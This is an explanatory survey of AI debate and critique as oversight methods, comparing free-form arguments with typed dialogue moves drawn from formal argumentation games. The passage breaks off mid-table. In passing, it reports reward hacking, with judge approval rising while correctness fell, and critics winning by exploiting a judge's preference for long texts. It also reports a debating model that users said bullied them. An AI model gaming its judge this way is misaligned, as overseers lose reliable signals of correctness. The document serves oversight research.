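# Typed dialogue moves in AI debate and critique: which ones help a judge find the truth

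## Debate, critique and the question of typed moves

AI debate is a way of supervising artificial intelligence in which two models argue about an answer and a judge, who may know less than either of them, decides which side is right. In critique, a related method, one model reports the faults it finds in another model's answer. In most experiments with either method, the models write ordinary text. Logicians studying argument developed a stricter format, the formal dialogue game, in which every utterance is a typed move. Each move is labelled with its function, such as challenging a claim, asking a question, conceding a point or qualifying a statement, and the rules fix which moves a speaker must, may or may not make at a given point. Researchers have only begun to test whether a judge finds the truth more often when the models have to argue in typed moves.

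### Why a judge needs help

Developers train language models in part by having a judge, either a person or a second model standing in for one, score their answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works only if the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

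A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a single verdict, because the model learns to repeat whatever the judge wrongly accepted. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge's approval kept rising during training, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. When the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts continued to match the correctness of the solutions for much longer, and the share of correct answers peaked about two percentage points higher.

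### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge unaided. A solution may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to spot. A second model can point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken and need a rebuttal. Debate lets this continue until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. In the simplest version, a zero-sum game, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether that holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

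Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument the debaters chose to contest, not every reason for and against each place. The original game already has a harsh rule about changing one's mind, because a debater who switches answers has admitted defeat. If Alice had abandoned Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost.

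The theoretical case for debate comes from an analogy with computational complexity. Suppose the judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, the judge can settle the questions that H(q) answers. If one model may supply a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds". If an opponent may then reply with y, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and with polynomially many turns, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

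Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in two, Bob points again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests. For a number of 100 binary digits this takes about 100 rounds, although the range holds about 10³⁰ numbers. Alice may only state counts, and Bob may only point to the half he disputes. The example depends on these narrow, fixed moves and on perfect play, while the later experiments with language models mostly used open text and players who were far from perfect.

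Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, and Irving and colleagues hold that debate works only if such evidence cannot be faked.

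### Consultancy, critics and discussions without a judge

Experimenters compare debate with simpler arrangements to find out what it adds. An unaided judge sees the question and the candidate answers and decides alone. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge can usually ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, but in open consultancy the model chooses which answer to defend.

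A critic can replace the second debater. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it without having to defend a rival answer, and the judge then rules on the solution.

Many papers also use the word "debate" for multi-agent discussion, in which several models exchange answers, revise them and settle the result by vote or consensus. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge. The distinction matters because the models' final positions determine the result of a discussion, so an error that persuades the group becomes its answer. The survey of earlier work in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) lists stress tests in which groups converged on shared misconceptions or did worse than one model reasoning alone. In *The Deliberative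 Illusion* (2026), when GPT-4.1 agents discussed ethical cases, the share of critical facts that the group retained fell from 100% to 47% over three rounds. A judge who reads the whole transcript can still see the facts from the first round. The judge also weighs a concession as evidence, whereas in a discussion it moves a vote.

### The hidden-story experiment

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the experiment that later work most often starts from. They took questions from QuALITY, a reading test on long texts, and used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the word pieces in which models process text). They kept only hard questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. The judge saw the question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, but only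 the debaters could read the story.

Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, writing simultaneously in each round. For every turn, the system generated sixteen drafts and a preference model picked the most persuasive. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool checked each quotation against the text and marked it verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one answer, with right and wrong answers given equal weight. Each debater had up to 150 words a turn and the consultant had 300, so the arguments totaled at most 900 words in either condition.

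Human judges picked the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and 60% of the time without a transcript. Model judges reached 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without a transcript, while a model judge that could read the full story reached about 92%. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people on the same 47 questions. The human figure without a transcript comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gap between it and debate is a rougher estimate than the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy.

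Khan and colleagues then read the transcripts of all the cases that human judges got wrong. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater defending the right answer chose poor quotations, and in 26% that debater did not respond adequately to the opponent's arguments. A rule requiring each side to answer every challenge could have helped with the inadequate responses, but poor choice of evidence was the more common problem.

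One variation comes close to testing move types. The model judge's accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and rose well above its level in the normal format when they could only quote, because free argument had mostly helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept both arguments and quotes in the main experiment because that is more natural for human readers. The finding concerns questions whose answers lie in a quotable text, and it may not extend to subjects without one.

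### When the judge can see everything

Because the story was hidden from the judge, it is unclear whether debate helped the judge reason or only supplied passages the judge could not otherwise read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated these two effects by testing nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same material as the debaters.

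Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the unaided judge, it gave a clear gain where there was a hidden article, except for the weakest judge, and even there a judge who simply read the article did better still. With everything in view the gains shrank or vanished. GPT-3.5 judged better with debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate than without it. (The strongest was the same model as the debaters, so debate had little to offer it.)

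The likely reason is that a quotation from a hidden article gives the judge information it can't get any other way. Once the judge has the article, a debater can add only reasoning, which helps only if a weak judge can follow it. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning has prepared models to answer questions directly far more than to assess arguments. They caution against reading too much into debate's wins over consultancy, because half the time a consultancy judge hears only the wrong side, which makes consultancy easy to beat. When the consultant could choose its own answer, the judge believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

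Newer tests have found gains without hidden material, but only under some conditions. Elasky and colleagues tested programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and found that adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings, those where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Later rebuttals added little. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy brought no gain. Among model judges that began without an implanted belief, the same debates raised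 GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

### What a typed move is

In all these experiments the debaters chose whether to attack, ask, concede or repeat themselves, and the protocol treated these moves alike. Prakash (2026) observes in *From Debate to Deliberation* that nothing in the protocol of a free exchange distinguishes a challenge from a proposal. Assigning each move a type makes the difference explicit.

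Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, argue about a short program that sorts a list of names. Alice claims that it works on every list. Bob replies that it crashes on an empty one. His reply is a challenge, a move that disputes a specific claim or demands a reason for it. If he attaches the error message, the message is his ground. Bob then asks whether Alice's claim covers lists in which a name occurs twice. This is a query, a move that makes her state her position and binds her to the answer. Alice says that her claim does cover them. She also accepts that the program crashes on an empty list, which is a concession, and limits her claim to lists with at least one name, which is a qualification. If she had withdrawn the claim altogether, the move would have been a retraction. Many dialogue games keep a commitment store, a public record of what each speaker has asserted or accepted and not withdrawn.

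By the end, the judge has less to decide. The empty list is no longer in dispute, and a single test with a repeated name could disprove Alice's remaining claim. In a worse exchange, Bob might challenge a correct line of code and send the judge to inspect it, or Alice might qualify her claim until it covers almost nothing and still ask to win.

### Four ways to impose types

The simplest way to require a move is to prompt for it, for instance by instructing the model to challenge one specific claim in every turn, but nothing forces the model to comply. Prompts can also suppress a move without anyone calling it a rule. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, and revised the prompts to reduce this. Debate described as "free-form" may therefore still restrict which moves debaters make.

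An output schema is stricter because the model has to fill in a fixed form that names the type of move, and software checks the form. Prakash defined fourteen types, including challenge, ask, ground and update, and the system rejected any invalid move and prompted the model again. The check ensures that the label is well formed but not that it fits the text, so a model can still label a restatement as a "challenge".

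Annotators or a classifier can also add the labels after the dialogue is over. *DeliChess* (2026) labels conversations between people solving chess puzzles together by function, such as requesting reasoning or evaluating an option. Because labels added afterwards don't change how people behave, they can show which moves accompany good results, but not whether requiring those moves would produce good results.

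The last way is training with a reward that depends on keeping to the rules. The clearest example so far is the word limit in the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues. Without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer texts and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticism. A limit of up to 150 words, set in the prompt and backed by a penalty on the reward, restored the balance but left less room for nuance. A designer could penalise a missing ground or an unanswered query in the same way.

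### Measuring whether the judge finds the truth

Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the obvious measure, but it can mislead. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 80% accurate. A judge that checks the answers and rejects most of the wrong ones, along with some correct ones, may score no higher.

| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
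| Correct answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| F1 on correct answers | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| F1 on wrong answers | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The judge who never looks has the higher accuracy. Macro-F1 corrects this by taking the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, correct and wrong, so a judge who ignores one class cannot score well. The F1 score for each class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the answers the judge rightly put in the class, FP those wrongly put there and FN those wrongly left out. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with whatever the proposer offers. The 2026 training study used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which guards against the same problem.

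False acceptance, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, should be reported separately because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning, whereas a wrongful rejection denies the model a reward it had earned. In the three pairings where a critic helped, false acceptance fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure the incentive that a protocol gives to the debater. They run it twice, once with a model arguing for the true answer and once for the false one, and record how strongly the judge believes the model each time. The agent score difference is

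ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that, the agent score difference is about 0.29, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities. The probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show why the measure is useful with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so the judge's accuracy would be just as high. The agent score difference is still zero, because the judge would have believed a wrong answer just as readily. OpenTrust therefore doesn't track the truth, which would require the judge to accept correct answers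 because they are correct.

### The comparison that would settle the matter

A direct test of typed moves would keep the models, questions, judge and token budget the same and change only the rules about moves. Few experiments come close. Prakash's typed system was a multi-agent discussion that used about 238,000 tokens per task, while free-form exchange among the same number of agents used about 9,500. It also added roles, phases and a shared workspace, so any advantage over free-form exchange could have several causes other than the labels.

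Budgets matter because a second speaker adds text as well as criticism. Elasky and colleagues tested this on their programming problems by giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one. Where debate had an advantage, the second consultant did not close the gap, which suggests that the critic helped by checking the answer rather than by adding text.

Incentives are harder to hold constant. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares standard debate, where neither side may switch answers, with a protocol that lets either side adopt the other's answer. But the new protocol also gives both models the shared goal of finding the correct answer, so it gives them a reason to concede as well as permission. To isolate the effect of allowing concessions, an experimenter would have to allow them while the debaters still compete, and separately give the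 debaters the shared goal while forbidding concessions. Another condition could have the debaters follow the typed rules but remove the labels from the text the judge reads. This would show whether the types change what the debaters write or only how the judge reads it.

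## The rules of formal dialogue games

Typed moves come from logicians who noticed that an argument can be bad even when every step in it is valid, and who looked for the fault in the conversation around it. Four works shaped the rules that researchers now try out on language models: Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970), a game Jim Mackenzie published in 1979, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and the framework Henry Prakken set out in 2005 and 2006.

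### Hamblin's commitment stores

Begging the question is a standard fallacy, but it does not fit logicians' traditional definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not. "The program works, because the program works" is valid, since every statement follows from itself. The argument fails because the listener doubted that the program works, and ordinary logic does not represent what a listener doubts or accepts.

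Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, proposed widening logic to include such a record. Course notes from McMaster University list three of his games: the medieval Obligation game, a version of the question-and-answer contests in Plato's early dialogues, and a "Why-Because system with questions". The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton points out that this last game lets one party ask the other for an argument, a move that later became the challenge. Hamblin's rules also set how each turn changes the commitment stores.

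In *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, Mackenzie (2011) recalls attending Hamblin's seminar and explains the form of the rules. Hamblin started from a dialogue that was legal up to a given point and defined which next moves would keep it legal. For example, after the question "Is it the case that p?", the other participant has to speak next and can't evade the question, because only three answers are legal: "p", "it is not the case that p", or "I'm not sure that p".

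A commitment is a public position that need not match the speaker's beliefs. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, gives the example of a suspect who knows he is guilty and pleads innocent. His plea commits him to his innocence, and he has to defend it. Commitments are useful for supervising language models because a judge can look up a model's statements but not its beliefs.

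### Mackenzie's questions and challenges

Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, designed a game in which begging the question is an illegal move. Speakers can make claims, challenge them, ask questions, retract, and demand that the other side resolve a contradiction. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, shows how the game blocks circular arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a program works, and Bob challenges this by asking why. Alice answers that its method is sound, and Bob asks why again. Alice can't now answer that the method must be sound because the program works. Bob's first challenge is still in his commitment store, and nobody may claim a statement that the listener is still challenging.

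In this game, a claim enters the listener's store as well as the speaker's, and the listener can remove it only by challenging it. Silence therefore counts as consent, which discourages speakers from ignoring awkward points. But the rule would be risky in AI debate, since an honest debater who overlooked a false claim would appear to have accepted it.

Mackenzie's game does little to keep speakers on the subject. Prakken constructs an exchange of five legal moves in which Wilma claims p, Bob claims q, Wilma asks about r, Bob denies r, and Wilma retracts s, which nobody had mentioned. The game also does not specify when a dialogue ends or who has won it.

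### Walton and Krabbe's persuasion games

Whether a move is appropriate depends on the conversation's purpose. Walton and Krabbe distinguish six types of dialogue by their goals. Persuasion resolves a difference of opinion, and negotiation resolves a conflict of interest. Information seeking passes on what one party knows, deliberation settles on a course of action, inquiry aims at shared knowledge, and a quarrel is a verbal fight. Judged debate is closest to persuasion, while multi-agent discussion looks more like inquiry or deliberation. A rule that suits one may therefore do harm in the other, and Prakken warns that his own rules, built for "verbal struggles", may suit investigation less well.

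Walton and Krabbe defined two persuasion games. The rigorous one covers disputes about what follows logically from the speakers' commitments. In the permissive one, speakers argue about substance and may give several arguments in a turn, but each turn has to answer every claim, argument and challenge in the other side's last turn. The permissive game also separates assertions from concessions within the commitment store, because a speaker has to defend an assertion when challenged but not a concession. If Bob accepts Alice's statement "for the sake of argument", he doesn't have to give a reason for it until he uses it as a premise in his own argument.

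The permissive game handles everyday arguments poorly because its logic has no exceptions. In Prakken's standard example, Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, Olga has to accept or challenge the unstated premise that if the car has an airbag, it is safe. If she accepts this premise and also accepts that the car has an airbag, it follows that the car is safe, and she has to concede this or take back one of the premises. She can't reply that airbags usually make a car safe but that newspapers have reported airbags inflating without cause, because the game has no counterarguments.

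### Prakken's moves and replies

Prakken's game allows counterarguments and uses a defeasible logic, in which a conclusion holds until a good enough objection defeats it. A rebutting counterargument supports the opposite conclusion, as when Olga argues that the car is unsafe because its top speed is very high. An undercutting counterargument denies that an argument's reason supports its conclusion, as when Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable sources on technology.

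Every move after the first must reply to a particular earlier move by the other side, either by attacking it or by surrendering to it. In the table, S stands for the premises of an argument.

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | why p | concede p | adds p |
| why p | p since S | retract p | none |
| p since S | why s, where s is one of the premises; a counterargument | concede a premise; concede p, if this is a counterargument | adds the premises and p |
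| concede p | none | none | adds p |
| retract p | none | none | removes p |

Nobody can attack a concession or a retraction, because either one ends that line of dispute. The table also allows a retraction only as a reply to "why", so a speaker can't withdraw a statement that nobody has challenged.

Prakken's 2006 review includes another common move, question p, which asks for the other side's opinion on p. The other side usually replies by claiming p, claiming its opposite, or declining to take a position. He leaves this move out of his own game because a good questioner often hides the point of a question. In his example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and only then whether all students are away in summer. The first two questions don't attack anything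 yet, so they don't fit a game in which players must name the target of every move.

### How the game decides who is ahead

In the older philosophical games, a dialogue ends when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. A stubborn speaker can therefore avoid losing by never giving in. Prakken instead defines who is ahead at every moment, using a status for each attacking move, in which term he includes the opening claim:

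- A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it, or if every attacking reply to it is out.
- Otherwise it is "out".

A move that nobody has answered is therefore in. To surrender to an argument, a speaker has to concede its conclusion, so a speaker who concedes only one premise can still attack the rest of the argument. The proponent is ahead while the opening claim is in, and the opponent is ahead while it is out. Software can work out who is ahead from the tree of replies, without reading the content of the moves.

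The status also determines whose turn it is. In the strict version, the speaker who is behind keeps the turn until getting ahead, and then the turn passes. Each attack must change who is ahead, and a speaker may surrender only where an attack would have changed who is ahead. Prakken calls such moves relevant. A looser version allows several attacks in one turn, which suits parties who can't answer each other immediately. That version would fit the experiment by Khan and colleagues better, since their debaters wrote simultaneously, although Prakken's definitions still put the moves in sequence.

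Formally, the dialogue ends when the next speaker has no legal move. This rarely happens, because people can nearly always find another premise to challenge. In practice, the parties stop by agreement or when they reach a limit, and the status at that point determines the result.

### A dialogue in ten moves

Suppose Alice and Bob argue about their sorting program again, this time under Prakken's strict rules. The dialogue uses five statements:

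- *works*: the program sorts every list correctly
- *approved*: a reviewer approved the code
- *tests*: the program passed all of its 500 tests
- *crash*: an error log records a crash on an empty list
- *old log*: the log comes from an earlier version of the program

Both sides accept that passing many tests is normally a good reason to think a program works, and that a recorded crash outweighs the passed tests. The number after each speaker's name shows which move the speaker is answering.

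| | Move | Alice's store | Bob's store | Opening claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: claim *works* | works | empty | in |
| 2 | Bob (1): why *works*? | works | empty | out |
| 3 | Alice (2): *works* since *approved* | works, approved | empty | in |
| 4 | Bob (3): why *approved*? | works, approved | empty | out |
| 5 | Alice (4): retract *approved* | works | empty | out |
| 6 | Alice (2): *works* since *tests* | works, tests | empty | in |
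| 7 | Bob (6): concede *tests* | works, tests | tests | in |
| 8 | Bob (6): not *works* since *crash* | works, tests | tests, crash, not works | out |
| 9 | Alice (8): *crash* proves nothing since *old log* | works, tests, old log, crash proves nothing | tests, crash, not works | in |
| 10 | Bob (9): concede *old log* | works, tests, old log, crash proves nothing | tests, crash, not works, old log | in |

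At move 5 Alice cannot say who approved the code, so she withdraws the statement. She is still behind and keeps the turn. At move 6 she goes back to Bob's first challenge with a better reason. At move 7 Bob accepts that reason's premise, but he can still argue that the premise isn't enough.

Moves 8 and 9 show how one reply can change statuses all the way up the tree. Bob's counterargument about the crash is in at first because nobody has answered it, so Alice's argument from the tests is out. Her argument from the reviewer is already out, which leaves Bob's original challenge without a successful answer. The challenge is therefore in, and the opening claim is out. Alice's reply about the old log then puts Bob's counterargument out, so her argument from the tests is back in, his challenge is out, and the opening claim is in.

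If the dialogue stops after move 10, Alice wins under Prakken's rules. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules nobody has won, because Alice still maintains her claim and Bob hasn't conceded it.

Bob would also have trouble conceding. His store contains the statement that the program doesn't work, so he would contradict himself by accepting that it does. An optional rule that commitments must stay consistent would forbid the concession. He can't withdraw his earlier conclusion first, because he may retract only what Alice has challenged, and she may challenge an argument's premises but not its conclusion. Prakken acknowledges the tension between replies, which concern one point in the dialogue, and commitments, which hold throughout. A designer who wants models to be able to change position would have to add a way for them to do so.

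### The faults the rules are meant to prevent

| Rule | Fault | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A challenged claim is out until its speaker supports it | Evading the burden of proof | Endless challenges to each new premise |
| A speaker can't challenge a premise after conceding it there; optional rules require consistent commitments and forbid challenges to one's own | Shifting position | Dropping one argument and trying another |
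| A speaker can't give the same reply to the same move twice | Repetition | The same point in different words |
| Every reply has to answer a particular move and be able to affect who is ahead | Irrelevance | A premise that has nothing to do with the claim |

Prakken calls the endless challenging "filibustering". Bob could have asked how Alice knows that the log is old, then how she knows that, and so on. Each challenge takes him one word and puts him ahead until she answers. Prakken suggests two remedies. The parties can agree beforehand on facts that nobody may dispute, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the statement. A judge in an AI debate could be that third party.

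The relevance rule depends only on a move's place in the tree. Prakken admits that an argument such as "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" might pass it. In a fully formal game, the logic has to reject an argument whose premise doesn't support its conclusion. When models debate in ordinary sentences, the weaker judge again has to decide whether the premise supports the conclusion.

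Stricter rules can also exclude good arguments. If each side may answer a move only once, Alice can't switch from citing the reviewer to citing the tests, so she loses at move 5 even though she had a better reason. Prakken shows that such a rule can even exclude an argument that no one could have made earlier because one of its premises came up only later in the dialogue. He thinks the right degree of strictness depends on the setting, but expects software to need more explicit rules than people do, since programs designed to win "will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing". He wrote this in 2005, and it also applies to models that developers train to win debates.

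### A legal win for a false claim

Suppose that everything Alice and Bob agreed on is true. The program passed 500 tests, and the log comes from an earlier version. But when a name occurs twice in a list, the program deletes one copy, and none of the tests contained a repeated name. Alice has won with a false claim, without lying or breaking a rule. Bob was right that the program doesn't work, but he lost because he gave the wrong reason.

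Prakken proved a result about finite dialogues that contain no surrenders and in which the players have made every counterargument that their stated premises allow. In such a dialogue, the proponent is ahead exactly when the premises left standing justify the opening claim. A premise is left standing if nobody challenged it or if its speaker answered the challenge. The verdict therefore depends on what the players said, so a fact that neither of them mentioned has no effect, and a false premise that nobody challenged counts as much as a true one.

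Hamblin accepted this consequence deliberately. According to the McMaster notes, he considered three standards for the premises of a good argument: that they are true, that the arguer knows them to be true, or that the parties accept them. He chose acceptance because in practice people argue from what they accept, and he called truth and validity "onlookers' concepts". In AI debate, the judge is an onlooker trying to find the truth.

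Some designers have written rules that depend on what the players believe. In a game by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), speakers may assert only what their own beliefs and the commitments made in the dialogue support, and they must concede a claim when its supporting arguments are good enough. An outsider can't check whether players follow such rules without access to their beliefs. Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, also shows that these rules can make a player too easy to convince. Suppose Alice believes that a program works, and her only reason is that she thinks it uses a proven method. Bob believes that it doesn't use that method. Alice asserts that the program works but doesn't give her reason. Bob has no argument that the program fails, and the rules let him treat Alice's claim as a reason for itself, so he has to concede, and the reason he would dispute never comes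 up.

The prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues avoids this problem because it ends with a single number that the judge can test. The quotation checker used by Khan and colleagues gave their judges a similar but weaker link to the facts. Dialogue rules can narrow a dispute to a specific ground, such as the date of a log file, but someone still has to check the file. Even checking the file wouldn't have helped with the repeated names, which Bob needed to think of himself.

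### Language models as players

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave a language model the rules of a dialogue game that descends from Mackenzie's. The game, called DE, has assertions, questions, challenges, withdrawals and demands for resolution. GPT-4 Turbo received the rules in its prompt. On each turn it had to state what it took to be the other side's position and strategy, state its own, and choose one of eight strategy labels, including "challenge", "question", "resolution" and "concession".

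In early trials with the original rules, the model challenged too much, sometimes questioning a user's statements point by point, and the rules didn't handle concessions well. De Wynter and Yuan therefore limited the number of questions and specified when the model should concede. They then collected 51 debates. In 28, a person debated the model with the rules. In 10, a person debated ordinary ChatGPT, and in the other 13, two models with the rules debated each other. The people chose their own topics, from cats and dogs to the legalisation of cannabis.

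| Participants' ratings, from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT | Model with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the debate | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Effectiveness at debating | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.1 | 3.8 |

People conceded in 1 of the 10 debates against ChatGPT and in 10 of the 28 against the model with rules. Some said its follow-up questions had made them examine their own views, while others complained that it bullied them or tried to make them believe they had contradicted themselves. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules, because the model with rules was also told to take the opposite side and change the user's mind, while ChatGPT was told to help the user get better at debating. The reported win rates also conflict. In one passage, the annotators gave people the win in 30% of the ChatGPT debates and 44% of those with rules, but in another the figures are 50% and 29%.

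The ratings measure how well participants received the debates, and most topics were matters of opinion with no correct answer. De Wynter and Yuan also wrote a prompt to check whether each strategy label fitted its turn, but they report no results from it. The study therefore shows that a model can keep up a coherent debate with the rules in its prompt, but not how often its moves were legal.

To test understanding, de Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators and four other models assess the same transcripts. Both groups extracted the arguments from each turn and rated, for example, whether the reasons were consistent, whether they supported the conclusion, and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The annotators' agreement with one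 another was 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators reached about 0.6 on the best individual criteria, but no model averaged more than about 0.3. The models often kept giving the same rating, and some failed to recognise arguments as arguments.

The models' verdicts also matched their own ratings poorly. On average, the models chose the player whose arguments they had given more points in 55% of debates, while the annotators did so in 73%. The models picked the second player, always an AI, in 62% of debates, compared with 37% for the annotators. They almost never declared a draw, while the annotators did so in 24% of debates.

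De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models can argue persuasively without understanding the dialogue. That is a strong conclusion to draw from disagreement with human ratings, and the gap was much smaller on the question of who won. On that question, agreement among the annotators was only 0.41, and the best model, GPT-4o, had an agreement of 0.49 with their combined verdict. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better. For typed debate, the ratings of individual arguments matter more than the verdicts, because a judge has to recognize whether a reason supports a claim to tell whether a debater has answered a challenge.

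## Challenges: saying what is wrong with an answer

A judge who accepts a solution must be satisfied with all of it, but one real fault is enough to reject it. A good challenge therefore replaces a long search with a short check. One programming problem used by Elasky and colleagues asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or for the answer that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total for a tree of n nodes is 2n − 1, but the proposed program refused only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the problem's sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. After a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through an input that neither debater had tried, with three nodes and a total below the minimum of 5. The judge found that the program would try to build this impossible tree, and rejected the program.

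### From disagreement to a failing input

A critic who says only "this is wrong" gives the judge a second opinion, which helps if the critic is usually right but leaves the judge nothing to check. If the critic asks for reasons, the "why?" of the formal games, the judge learns something only from the reply. A critic can also point to a located fault, the line, step or input at which the answer fails, and the judge can then test it without trusting anyone. The critics in the experiments below mostly mix disagreement with located faults, and none of these experiments tests a demand for reasons on its own.

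Two critiques of the same wrong program in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) show how much evidence can matter. The program used a simple formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critique called the formula "almost certainly wrong" but found that the formula gave the right result in every small case the critique worked out. The judge model still put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. The other critique gave a counterexample, a star with two arms of length one, and said that the right answer was 4 but the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

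The right answer is 5, made up of one step out, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other end. The program does fail on that input, so the judge's verdict was right, but the judge accepted a false figure. The weaker critique used the same input but gave the answer incorrectly as 6. The judge had to reply with a single word, so it had no room to check the arithmetic. This single example was chosen for its contrast, so it can't show how often a counterexample decides the verdict.

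In its strongest critique of another program, the critic gave a "concrete failing case", worked through it, and concluded that the program got it right. An output schema that requires a ground for every challenge would have accepted this challenge.

### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of whether a critic helps a judge who can see the whole problem. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where hidden tests determined whether a program was correct, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and get every cell of a new grid right.

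In each pair, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged. The proposer and critic spoke simultaneously in each of two rounds, and neither could change position. The table compares debate with consultancy, and its last column shows the percentage of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Wrong acceptances, consultancy to debate |
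|---|---|---|---|---|
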